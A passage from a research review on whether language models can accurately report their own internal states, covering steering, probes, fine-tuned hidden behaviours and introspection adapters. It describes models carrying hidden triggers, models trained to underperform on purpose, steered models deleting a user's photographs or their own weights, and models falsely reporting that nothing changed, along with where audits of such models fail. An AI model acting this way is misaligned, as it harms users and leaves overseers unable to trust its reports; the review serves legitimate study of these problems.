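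| Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary | 22% | 20% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, self-referential | 45% | 22% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ordinary | 9% | 15% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, self-referential | 16% | 27% | 85% | 85% |

The prompt raised Qwen's claims about itself by 26 points and Llama's by 23, while the classifier's reading hardly rose or even fell. That is roughly how insincere claims would look, and the reverse of what the steering study suggests. But the prompt also lowered both models' confidence that humans are conscious, and the classifier's reading for humans dropped just as sharply, so the prompt may have confused the models, the classifier, or both. Much of the rise in claims came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states.

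The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Kaiser and Enderby did no steering and used an earlier Llama model. To reconcile the findings, they suggest, but did not test, that suppressing the features may make the model start to believe it is conscious, rather than stop it from lying about a belief it already had. They also point out that a sincere model can be wrong about itself, as people often are, so a sincere denial would not prove that the model has no experiences.

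Their other questions show why a test of bodily claims needs an unsteered run and a question that specifies who "you" is, such as "Do you, the language model, have hands?" Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave an average probability of 58% to "yes" when asked about hearing, touch, smell and taste. For language models in general, the figure was 12%. Written reasoning from other models suggests that they often took "you" to mean the user.

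### Separating a role's words from a truth signal

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) show in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* how an experimenter might test whether a model's beliefs have changed. They had models play historical figures and collected statements that are false today but that the figure would have accepted. One statement for Charles Darwin was that an invisible aether carries light waves. A linear probe trained on ordinary true and false sentences then scored each statement on a scale where 0 is the average for false sentences and 1 is the average for true ones.

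Given a detailed prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character. But prompts, examples and light training on in-character answers barely changed how the false statements were classified from its activations. The researchers compared the light training with two deeper kinds. Character training teaches a model a worldview and then trains it on self-descriptions written in character. The other kind trains a model on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, a broad turn towards harmful views that follows narrow training. The researchers also had each model assert a false claim, challenged it with "Are you sure?", and checked separately whether it would reason from the claim.

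| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shift in the last row is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. The most important contrast here is within the first row, where a model can speak fluently as Darwin while its activations still group Darwin's mistakes with falsehoods. The model also drops most of those mistakes when challenged, often while staying in the role.

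The same measurements would help distinguish three explanations of the steering result. If suppression stops Llama from lying, the linear probe should class "I am conscious" as true even before steering, and steering should change only the answer. If suppression changes the model's belief, the probe's classification should change from false to true along with the answer. If suppression changes only what the model says, the model should answer yes while the probe still classes the statement as false. The classifier results for the earlier Llama are evidence against the first explanation but don't rule out the other two.

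This test would need care because, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, a truth probe may partly track how plausible a sentence sounds. Their data suggest this, since the outdated beliefs scored 0.43 after the light training and only 0.05 of that came from the training. Their probe was also no better than chance in some middle layers of Llama when the text was in chat format, though it worked well in a later layer. If the steering vector points partly along the probe's direction, adding it changes the reading, whatever happens to the model's beliefs. An experimenter could check for this with sentences about bruises or capital cities, whose readings should not change.

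A reading of "true" may also reflect what a character believes. Berger and Dung cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which a direction that tracked truth changed with the model's role. If suppressing the features turns Llama into a character who believes it is conscious, its claim to be conscious might read as "true" because the character believes it.

### A vector that gives everything a mind

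Steering that makes a model call itself conscious may also make it call other things conscious, such as a car. The feature experiment did not test for this, but Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) did in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*. They built a vector by taking the average activations on texts in which a chatbot affirms being conscious and subtracting the average on texts in which it denies it. They added the vector to Llama-3-8B and two Gemma 2 models, and asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 how far various things have minds, intentions or feelings.

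| Rated | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | +4.87 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | +4.54 |
| Technology, such as cars and televisions | 1.88 | 6.82 | +4.94 |
| Nature, such as mountains and the wind | 2.26 | 6.99 | +4.73 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | +3.50 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | +0.11 |

Kim and colleagues chose the layer and dose partly by how much the self-ratings rose, so the first row was bound to show an increase, unlike the other rows. The model's ratings of itself rose 0.33 points more than its ratings of chatbots and 0.07 points less than its ratings of technology. The difference between its ratings of itself and of chatbots was not statistically significant with or without steering. The comparison is rough because the questions about the model were worded differently from the others, but it gives no sign that the vector specifically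 affects the model's view of itself.

The vector may pull every rating towards 7 rather than act on views about minds. Nearly every steered average is close to 7, whatever the subject, and the rating for humans may have changed little only because it started near there. In Gemma-2-9B, where humans started at 7.72, steering lowered their rating to 6.84. Asking for ratings that have nothing to do with minds, such as how durable a car is, would test this explanation. Kim and colleagues used such questions when they compared directions inside the model, and the same questions would work as a control for the steered ratings.

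The vector also affected answers on other scales. Belief in the supernatural rose from 1.20 to 2.11 out of 3, with increases on all 13 items, including werewolves and the Loch Ness monster. A general pull towards agreement could explain this, but a pull towards one number can't. A change of character could also explain it, because someone who thinks that mountains have minds might well believe in ghosts. Scores on tests of general knowledge and social reasoning hardly changed, so the models had not simply broken down.

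Kim and colleagues interpret the results as a link between a model's claims about its own mind and its tendency to attribute minds to other things. They also found that removing the effects of safety training raised the same ratings by a smaller amount, to 4.77 for the model itself and 4.33 for nature. The denial of consciousness in these models therefore seems linked to safety training. Berg and colleagues had argued against that explanation for Llama 3.3 70B because suppression did not produce more harmful content.

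The deception features may work differently from the consciousness vector. The model repeated fewer popular misconceptions when these features were suppressed than when they were amplified, whereas the consciousness vector increased belief in werewolves and astrology. If suppression had simply made the model more credulous, the model should have done worse on TruthfulQA. But establishing that the 96% reflects a claim about the self requires asking the suppressed model the same question about something else. After the self-referential prompt, an experimenter could ask whether the user's laptop is conscious in this moment. If the suppressed model said "yes" nearly as often, the steering would have changed how readily Llama attributes consciousness to anything, including itself.

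## Injected emotions that change behaviour but are not reported

The consciousness vector changed models' descriptions of themselves. Other vectors change a model's behaviour while its self-reports still indicate that nothing is different. Kocielnik and colleagues saw this mainly in one card game. Emotion vectors give a stronger test because they can make a model delete a user's photographs.

### A direction for pain

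In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction in 25 open models that separates pain from other unpleasant things. They wrote sentences about pain in a broad sense, including injury, grief, humiliation, acting against one's values and repeated failure. Their comparison sentences covered fear, anger and disgust, bad events in the world, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets, then subtracted the main directions along which the comparison sentences vary. The second step is similar to how Kocielnik and colleagues removed shortcuts.

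The direction separated the two sets of sentences well in every model, but its name may be misleading. Its cosine similarity to the direction for negative emotion was only 0.21, partly because the method subtracts negative emotion. When the team built every direction against neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.77. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) adds that simple word vectors, which record only which words occur together, can also separate pain sentences from everyday ones. On this view, the separation alone doesn't show that a model represents pain. Tagliabue and colleagues reply that word vectors don't reproduce the direction's stronger response to harm aimed at the model than to a user's suffering.

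Steered models also wrote less about pain than the name suggests, and they hardly ever mentioned a body. As the steering got stronger, they described feeling lost or trapped, then called themselves worthless or a failure, and finally produced repetition or nonsense. A test that accepts only the word "pain" could therefore miss a fair description of the state.

A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B was told to press one of two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other turned on a desk lamp. The model never chose deletion without steering, but it did so in 10% of trials with a sadness direction and 83% with the pain direction, which had the same length. It also chose to delete its own weights rather than turn on the lamp in 88% of trials. Its accuracy on factual questions did not change.

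Tagliabue and colleagues claimed in their paper's original title that models act to relieve the harm, but they no longer think so. In one test, the steered model could delete the photos or use a switch connected to nothing. It deleted the photos in 75% of trials when the deletion button offered no relief, and in 55% when the button promised to relieve the model's pain. It also pressed a harmless relief button less often than the unsteered model did. When asked which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. The vector may make the model more likely to select the harmful option without giving it the goal of doing harm, so "I keep picking the deletion button" might be a more accurate report than "I am in pain".

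### 52,920 reports

In November 2026, Ferrara applied his masked-introspection framework to this direction in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. He tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, as well as both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the models from denying feelings. Tagliabue's team needed the adapter because the released 32B model responded with a denial to all eight of their trial questions about its state.

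Each model did 120 neutral tasks with a vector active while it read the task and wrote its answer. Ferrara then asked what had changed, in a new turn without steering. In one version he kept the vector's effect on the earlier part of the conversation, and in the other, the text-only control, he removed it everywhere. He used three wordings of the question, four doses from 0.3 to 1.5 and six directions (pain, sadness, fear and three impact-matched random ones). With one set of sham reports, that makes

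120 × 3 × (6 × 4 × 2 + 1) = 17,640 reports

for each model, and 52,920 for Llama, Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B with its adapter.

These three models almost never named an injected emotion unless the altered text already gave it away. Ferrara looked for trials in which the model named the emotion when the vector's effect was kept, but not when it had only the text to go on. In 106 of the 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and dose, he found none in 120 trials, and in the other two he found a single such trial. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding none in 120 trials would be (1 − p)¹²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.5%. In those 106 combinations, keeping the vector's effect therefore probably raised the naming rate by less than 2.5 percentage points over the text alone.

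Llama was the only model that named pain, and only at the highest dose with the wording that mentions injected patterns. It named pain in 4 of 120 trials with the injection and in 3 of the same 120 with the text alone. Under the same settings, it detected a change in 8 trials where it detected none with the text alone, but it did not identify the change as pain.

The larger model, Qwen2.5-32B without its adapter, reported even less, answering in all 17,640 reports that nothing had changed. In 8,640 of these, the vector's effect was still present in the earlier conversation, so the answer was false when judged by the model's internal state.

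The information was available in the activations at the point where the models answered. A linear probe there distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy in the three smaller configurations, compared with 58–77% when only the altered text remained. Ferrara also trained reporters on 80 tasks. The reporters based on the 7B and 8B models named the right condition on all 40 held-out tasks, while the untrained models never named an emotion on them.

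None of Ferrara's other question formats, including the two-option choice and the sentence completion, made the models name pain significantly more often than the text alone did. Some other states had weak effects. In Qwen at the highest dose, injecting joy, calm, ocean or music raised the probability of the matching label more than that of any other option in 15% to 55% of tasks, compared with 9% expected by chance. Pain and sadness never met his test for such an effect.

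### When "I feel pain" is leakage

In these runs, the model answered without active steering. A model might describe a state better while the state is active, so Ferrara also ran the test with the steering vector on during both the question and the answer. At a dose of 0.6, close to the one that changed behaviour in the original study, Qwen-7B named pain in 1.9% of reports when used with its adapter, and the other four configurations never named it.

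At a dose of 1.5, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and in 38.3% of trials where Ferrara asked the steered model about the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The difference was −0.6 points after rounding, so the vector seems to have put pain into whatever Llama was describing. From the self-reports alone, an experimenter might have concluded that Llama had begun to notice its state. Qwen-7B's answers show how a vector can affect both kinds of description. When asked how it felt, the model called itself "so damned worthless, alone", and when asked about someone else's passage on a kitchen table, it wrote "If I'm alone, I'm worthless".

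Ferrara warns that the comparison has little statistical power at this dose, because most reports no longer answered the question. The 95% interval for Llama's difference runs from −10.8 to 9.7 points, so the result can't rule out a self-report effect of several points. He therefore puts more weight on the lower dose.

The unsteered reader recognized pain in 15% to 79% of the answers written under strong pain steering, depending on the configuration. The 79% was for answers from Qwen-7B with its adapter, which named pain in only 2.2% of its reports about itself at the same steering strength.

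### The exceptions for fear and sadness

The results for fear and sadness were less uniform. Ferrara tested 20 combinations of two emotions, two doses and five configurations. In six of them, the steered model named the emotion significantly more often in answers about itself than in answers about the neutral passage.

| Emotion | Model | Dose | About itself | About the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
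| Fear | Qwen-7B | 1.5 | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| Fear | Qwen-32B | 1.5 | 15.8% | 0% |
| Fear | Qwen-7B with adapter | 0.6 | 11.9% | 1.7% |
| Fear | Llama-8B | 0.6 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Sadness | Qwen-32B | 1.5 | 43.9% | 28.3% |
| Sadness | Llama-8B | 1.5 | 5.3% | 0.8% |

Two sadness cells showed a difference in the opposite direction. Chance alone should produce about one clear difference in 20 comparisons, so some of these gaps are probably real. A general rise in the use of the word "fear" can't explain why Qwen-7B used it five times as often about itself.

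Two explanations other than state tracking remain plausible. When the model described itself, it could see an answer it had written under fear steering, whereas the control passage came from an unsteered run. An unsteered reader recognized fear in 62% to 78% of the fear-steered answers, so Qwen-7B could have reached its 37.2% by reading its own words. The gap would also appear if steering made the model speak as a frightened character, since such a character would have no reason to find fear in a description of a kitchen table.

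The excess would count as evidence of state tracking only if it persisted when the earlier answer was the same unsteered text in every condition. The experimenter would also have to ask the same question about another assistant, instead of asking about the tone of a passage. Stopping the steering before the answer would reduce leakage. Ferrara's main runs did this, and in them the state barely increased how often models named fear or sadness. If the excess appeared under all these conditions, removing only the fear component from the stored activations should eliminate it.

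### Deleting photographs without reporting a change

Ferrara repeated the choice between the user's photographs and the desk lamp in models with and without the adapter. The table shows how often each model deleted the photographs.

| Model | Unsteered | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 1.7% | 44.3% | 19.8% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| Qwen-7B with adapter | 1.7% | 29.5% | 7.2% | 0% | 15.3% |
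| Qwen-32B | 0% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 3.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-32B with adapter | 0% | 83.4% | 15.8% | 4.2% | 7.7% |

The adapter therefore can't be causing the 32B model to delete the photographs. The pain direction also had a much larger effect in that model than the other directions, although the single random direction matched it in length but not in impact.

Pain had a less distinctive effect when the alternative was a switch connected to nothing. In the 32B model without its adapter, pain and sadness each led to deletion in about 56% of trials. In another version of that choice, with a button described as bringing relief, the model under pain steering deleted the photographs in 92.1% of trials when that button was described first and 15.8% when it was described second. Part of the change in behaviour is therefore a tendency to choose the option described first, which the model would have little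 reason to report as an emotion.

Ferrara asked for a report after each choice involving a relief button. Qwen-32B without its adapter made 373 harmful choices in 1,212 trials under pain steering. None of its reports named pain or mentioned any change.

Qwen-7B sometimes named pain, but it did so more often without the vector's effect. After a harmful choice, it named pain in 5.8% of trials with the effect kept and in 15.2% when it read the same conversation without the effect. It could have taken the word from the button descriptions, which mentioned the model's pain. An auditor who saw only the reports, and not this comparison, might mistake them for a sign that the model had some awareness of its state.

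### Resetting a state while denying it

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, a September 2026 study by Berg and Kaiser, gives a model a way to act on the steering. Their vector separates passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, from passages about bad ones, such as dread and frustration. They told OLMo-2-32B that it was in a technical configuration session, then steered it with the vector, which they called an "adjustment" and did not explain. They then gave it one tool that applied the adjustment and another that cleared it.

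The model used the clearing tool on about 35% of turns under negative steering at full strength and 21% at half strength. It did so on only 4–5% of turns under positive steering and about 7% under random directions, so it was not simply clearing any disturbance. In one conversation, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences and called the clearing tool in the same reply.

The denial and the tool call don't strictly contradict each other, because a system can correct a fault without experiencing anything. The model also said in the reply that its "functionality remains the same" while the vector was active. That claim is easier to check, and it was false judged by the model's internal state.

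The model might also call the tool for a simpler reason than responding to the state. Negative steering makes the text gloomier, and the model might clear the adjustment because of what it has just written, or because gloomy text makes a word like "reset" more likely. Berg and Kaiser ran this experiment on only one model, and they acknowledge that it doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of the hidden state. Giving the tools neutral names and swapping their functions between conversations would help separate the two.

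Their main experiments do separate the two effects. Without steering, a model first wrote descriptions of two meaningless "zones". The researchers then had it process the same text with the vector active only during the passages about one zone, switched the vector off, and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. Positive steering made the steered zone more attractive and negative steering less so, with clear effects in five of the seven models. The text was identical in every condition, so changes in wording can't explain the effects.

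It is less clear that this state was the model's own. When the passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering on those passages changed the model's own choice by about as much. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The vector seems to have made the model treat the zone as good or bad for anyone. Such a model might correctly say that the zone is unpleasant and still have nothing to report about how it feels.

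The pain direction did not lead to the same use of the tool. In tests by Tagliabue and colleagues, OLMo-2-32B cleared pain steering on 2–5% of turns, below the 7–9% for random directions. Llama-3.1-8B never called the tool in 1,399 steered turns, even though some of its replies described the state as "a crushing, oppressive force". By contrast, OLMo acted on a different negative vector while denying any experience.

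### No access, or a habit of denial?

A model may fail to report a state because nothing carries the information from its activations to its answer, or because training has taught it to deny having such states. Models do have this habit of denial. Šekrst (2026) traced the phrase "as an AI language model" through the training texts of small open models in *Who Put the I in AI?*. The phrase never occurs in the Pile, a large collection assembled before chatbot transcripts were common, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer collection. In the curated dialogues used to turn a model into an assistant, it occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens.

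The finished model's denial also depended on how Šekrst asked. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but answered yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better as evidence than trained affirmations. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which tests 115 models, likewise finds that denial varies with context. Models that had chosen to write about consciousness were less likely to deny experience later in the conversation.

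Denying inner states can keep a model from reporting them accurately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes training five models on pairs of answers to favour those that affirmed inner states over those that denied them. In one version, the favoured answers claimed only a functional counterpart to a human feeling. With that version, at a moderate steering strength, all five models detected injected concepts better, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to sound emotional mostly increased false alarms, and training them to hedge had no effect. The content of the denial therefore mattered, not just the style.

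Ferrara's results for pain fit this explanation less well. If denial were the only obstacle, the adapter that removes it should have led to correct reports. Instead, under one wording, the adapter made Qwen-7B report "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, whether or not anything had been injected. The adapter had replaced one default answer with another, and on sham trials the new answer was a false self-attribution caused by training. If training discouraged all claims of feeling, it should also have blocked reports of joy and calm, yet both left traces in Qwen's answers. Training could still discourage claims of suffering in particular.

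But the adapter may be a poor way to remove denial. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that training models to imitate affirming answers, without contrasting them with denials, often led to indiscriminate claims. The adapter's effect on Qwen-7B looks similar. None of these studies ran the fairer test of injecting pain into a model trained on affirming answers contrasted with denials.

Some of the under-reporting is unrelated to access to activations. At the highest dose, models in the text-only control named pain in only 5 of 1,800 reports on their own pain-steered answers. One of the three wordings told them to ignore the content of their answer, which explains part of the gap with the unsteered reader, but the other two wordings did not include that instruction.

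Models trained to report their internal states suggest that access to those states is also limited. If models could generally describe their states and earlier training had only blocked them from doing so, learning to report some states should help them report others. Ferrara trained Qwen-7B to report six directions and tested it on five new ones. Under the wording used in training, it named the new ones in at most 6% of trials and called sadness "pain" every time. This is not conclusive, because the training never rewarded the new labels and may have taught the model to avoid them. When Ferrara used a wording the model had not practised and asked how it felt, it named anger correctly in 51% of trials and sadness in 17.5%.

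## Fine-tuned behaviours and models trained to report on themselves

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, gives a useful comparison with steering. The experimenter trains a chosen behaviour into the model and can check that the model shows it. A claim to have the behaviour is then true when the trained model makes it and false when a model without that training does. Some researchers train only the behaviour and test whether the model can describe it. Others also train the model to report on itself, as Ferrara did with injected emotions.

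### Describing a learned taste for risk

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions such as whether to take $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The training answer was always the letter of the riskier option, and the questions avoided words like "risk" and "safe". They then asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word. The answer was "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A model trained to choose the safer options always answered "cautious". GPT-4o without fine-tuning most often answered "balanced" or "cautious".

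One of the team's questions makes it harder to explain those answers as a push towards words about risk. They told the models that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked a question unrelated to risk, such as what photosynthesis is. The models trained to take risks leaned more towards German than those trained to avoid them.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kocielnik and colleagues, whose vectors built from a model's own bets hardly changed how it described itself. The variety of the training may explain the difference, because Betley and colleagues used questions about money, pencils, cars and much else instead of a single card game. Variety may also explain the results with Zhu and colleagues' vector.

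The fine-tuned models also attributed some of their new taste for risk to other people. They rated "my friend Lucy" as more risk-seeking than they had before fine-tuning, though the effect was weaker than for themselves. They had no information about Lucy, so this part of the effect can't be self-knowledge. Betley and colleagues then added training questions about six other people, with the answers that ordinary GPT-4o would give. After this, the models almost stopped attributing the trait to others, even people who were not in the new questions, while their claims about themselves barely weakened. Whether a model attributes a learned trait specifically to itself therefore depends partly on whether its training contrasts it with others.

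The team also tested claims about triggers, which are features of a prompt that switch a behaviour on. They trained models to steer users towards saying one secret word if the prompt contained one kind of code, and another word if it contained a different kind. For comparison, they trained other models on the same conversations with the codes assigned at random. They asked each model whether its behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. Models with a trigger gave "yes" an average probability of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for models without one.

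The second figure is a high rate of false self-attribution. If an auditor started with even odds that a model had a trigger, and treated these averages as rates of answering "yes", a "yes" would raise the probability only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75) = 56%.

A "no" would be more informative, since it would lower the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25), or 17%. None of the models could name its trigger.

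### One vector for the choice and the claim

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the risk experiment with Gemma 3 12B to find out what the training changes. They trained an adapter at a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations for a training question and for a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay along almost the same line for every token, so the training had in effect produced a steering vector. They then trained a steering vector directly on the risky or safe choices, instead of an adapter. With this vector added, the model also described its attitude to risk correctly.

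Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, went further by using the smallest possible adapter. It has rank 1, which means that it adds

Δh = s(a · x)b

to the activations. Here x is the layer's input, a and b are trained lists of numbers, and s is a fixed scale. The input affects only how much of b the adapter adds, so every change lies along one direction by design. They also trained steering vectors with no adapter. The table shows how often the models' self-descriptions matched their training on risky choices, insecure code, and a game of getting the user to say "ring" or "spring".

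| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Trained steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

These scores measure only what the models said, so they don't show that the vector for insecure code also produced insecure code. The vectors for risk and for code were nearly at right angles, and applying either one to questions about the other behaviour produced matching self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. A general direction for self-awareness should have worked for both behaviours.

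Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them for many tasks, and that training on choices strengthens the concept, which then affects both the choices and the self-description. If so, the model doesn't have to observe its own behaviour to describe it, and its claim could be a case of causal bypassing. The logit lens supports this explanation, because the vector from the safety-trained model points towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering", which could affect the self-description directly.

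The claim is still true, and it is more than a lucky guess if the same vector causes both the risk-taking and the self-report. But later training could change one without the other. To test this, an experimenter could retrain the risk-seeking model to make safe choices, again without any questions about itself, and check whether its self-description changed back.

A fixed vector can also have different effects in different contexts. Wang and colleagues trained one to make Gemma take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. Although they added the vector on every run, the model followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, apparently because the vector changed which earlier tokens the model attended to. A single vector could therefore also make a model describe itself as bold and Lucy as ordinary. However, the model did not report its trigger correctly, and it did worse on questions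 about the trigger than Gemma had before training.

### Injecting the trace of a behaviour

If fine-tuning leaves a direction behind, researchers can inject that direction and see whether the model reports the behaviour more often. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, a July 2026 paper by Kutsyk and Zieliński, includes a small test of this kind in Qwen3-14B. For each behaviour, they computed what training had changed on prompts unrelated to it:

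trace = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before it

They then added the trace at half strength to every layer of the model that had learned the behaviour. They asked the model 12 questions, started its answers with the opening words of an admission, and counted the questions that got at least one correct description.

| Behaviour learned | Change in share of questions | Change in number of questions |
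|---|---|---|
| Naming former German cities, which led to unprompted talk of German nationalism | +0.25 | +3 |
| Giving false answers to trivia questions, which led to false answers in general | −0.08 | −1 |
| Adding poison to fish recipes, which led to harmful advice in general | −0.58 | −7 |

A gain of three questions out of 12 could easily be chance, but the loss of seven is harder to dismiss. It shows that strengthening the trace of a behaviour can make a model worse at reporting it. According to the logit lens, the German trace promoted words such as "Germany" and "Deutschland", while the other two promoted openings such as "Sure" and "Certainly". A possible reason for the loss is that those two traces pushed the model towards an ordinary assistant's answer.

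Even the gain looks partly like leakage, because the steered answers contained fragments such as "the German Reich" but few clear statements about a habit. The test also has no random direction and no question about another model. All three models already had the behaviours, so any additional reports of them were true. To test for false self-attribution, an experimenter would have to inject the German trace into a model without that training and ask that model whether it brings up German history unprompted.

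Kutsyk and Zieliński also steered their model that had learned to switch to French when a trigger appeared. They steered it with the difference between its activations on training prompts and on neutral ones. At high steering strength, 99.8% of the answers were in French and none described the habit in English. At the best of the weaker settings, the model clearly described the habit on 8% of prompts.

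### Training models to detect steering

*Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven models to detect and name injected concepts. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector, and the model had to name the concept. The others included clean runs and runs with random noise, which trained the models to answer no when there was no injected concept. The table gives results for 121 concepts not in the training set.

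| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection on clean runs in this test. In a separate comparison of injection positions, Gemma falsely reported one on 4% to 6% of clean runs. When the researchers trained and tested Gemma with injections a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported an injection on every clean run but on only 44% of runs with a real one.

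The dose mattered in the way that a simple statistical model predicts. How easy a vector is to detect should depend on

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ describes how the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. The expression measures how far steering moves the activations compared with their usual variation in that direction. Detection should then rise sharply once the dose passes some threshold, and in Gemma it rose from 0% at a dose of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

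Gemma's ability to detect injected vectors transferred only to vectors that resembled those used in training. The researchers built vectors for the same concepts by other methods and scaled them all to the same length. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors, but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. It also reported only 6% of random noise injections, which the researchers count as a success because they had trained it to reject noise. But noise alters the model's activations too, so a "no" from Gemma doesn't mean that nobody has intervened. Gemma had learned to recognise a family of directions, and a trait vector outside that family could change how the model describes itself without being detected.

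Detection didn't help the models resist steering either. When steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 14.1% of the time before detection training and 39.6% after. This may be partly because the trained models stayed fluent under strong steering, while untrained ones often produced gibberish. A model can therefore correctly report that it is being steered and still make the false claims the steering promotes.

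### Confessing to behaviours that are absent

*Introspection Adapters* trains a single adapter that can be attached to many different fine-tuned models to make each one describe its own behaviour. The researchers trained it on hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each fine-tuned to have a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. On the benchmark of 56 models with concealed behaviours, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50.

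The researchers report that the adapter also produces many false confessions, with the highest false-positive rate when they attach it to the original Llama model, which has no implanted behaviour. In that case, many of the confessions describe behaviours from the adapter's training set. The adapter seems to have learned to treat the other copies' habits as plausible things to confess.

Kutsyk and Zieliński measured the problem in eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and compared the general adapter with one they trained separately for each model.

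| | General adapter | Adapter for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct report | 39% | 66% |
| Answers claiming a wrong behaviour | 59% | 29% |

Human raters found a smaller difference in false claims, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. For the model that switched into French, the general adapter correctly reported the behaviour on none of 100 questions, and at least 99% of its answers confidently described some other habit. One of the eight models had no hidden behaviour, and the general adapter's wrong answers about it were also mostly invented quirks. Even when the two adapters named the right behaviour, they often made up the condition that triggers it.

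The general adapter's training helps explain this. Every model in its training set came with a behaviour to report, just as every example in Hahami and colleagues' training contained an injection. In one category of models, the behaviour was meant to be rare, and some models never showed it in tests. The researchers kept these models because removing them made little difference, so the adapter was also trained to claim behaviours that nobody had observed. The mix of examples matters too. Adding harmless roles to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports on one part of the benchmark from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the adapter learned to expect something harmless.

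The researchers tested the adapter on two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. With the adapter, these models admitted to something of this kind in 33.0% of their answers, compared with a false-alarm rate of 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours. The difference suggests that the adapter picked up a real signal. But the admissions named the wrong subjects and mentioned passwords, as the adapter's training examples did, so an auditor could trust the general admission more than its details.

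### What a trained report can show

As with Ferrara's trained reporters, a correct report shows that the information was available in the model, but not that the model used it before the training.

The separate adapters that Kutsyk and Zieliński trained for each model make this especially clear. They first extracted a direction v for the behaviour from the model's activations on its own training data. Part of the adapter's training then penalised

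max(0, η − cos(h, v)),

where h is the activation during the self-report and η is a target of 0.2. The penalty disappears once h points far enough towards v, so the adapter learns to do something much like steering. (Other parts of the training keep the answer in coherent English.) When the researchers replaced v with a rotated version unrelated to the behaviour, none of 500 answers described it correctly. The content of the report therefore depends on a direction that the researchers found and the adapter reinforces, and the untrained model may never have used it to describe itself.

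These reports track what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained an adapter for each of five stages of the French-switching model's training. The adapters got correct reports on at most 8% of questions before the model had properly learned the habit, and on more than half afterwards. An adapter that only repeated the training texts should have done equally well at every stage.

*Introspection Adapters* argues that training mostly brings out an existing ability, because very small changes are enough. In Qwen3-14B, adding one trained vector at a single layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38. The vector was the same for every model, so simple leakage from it can't explain why different models correctly reported different behaviours. The researchers suggest that the vector puts the model into an "introspection mode", though they don't claim that this is introspection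 in the strict sense.

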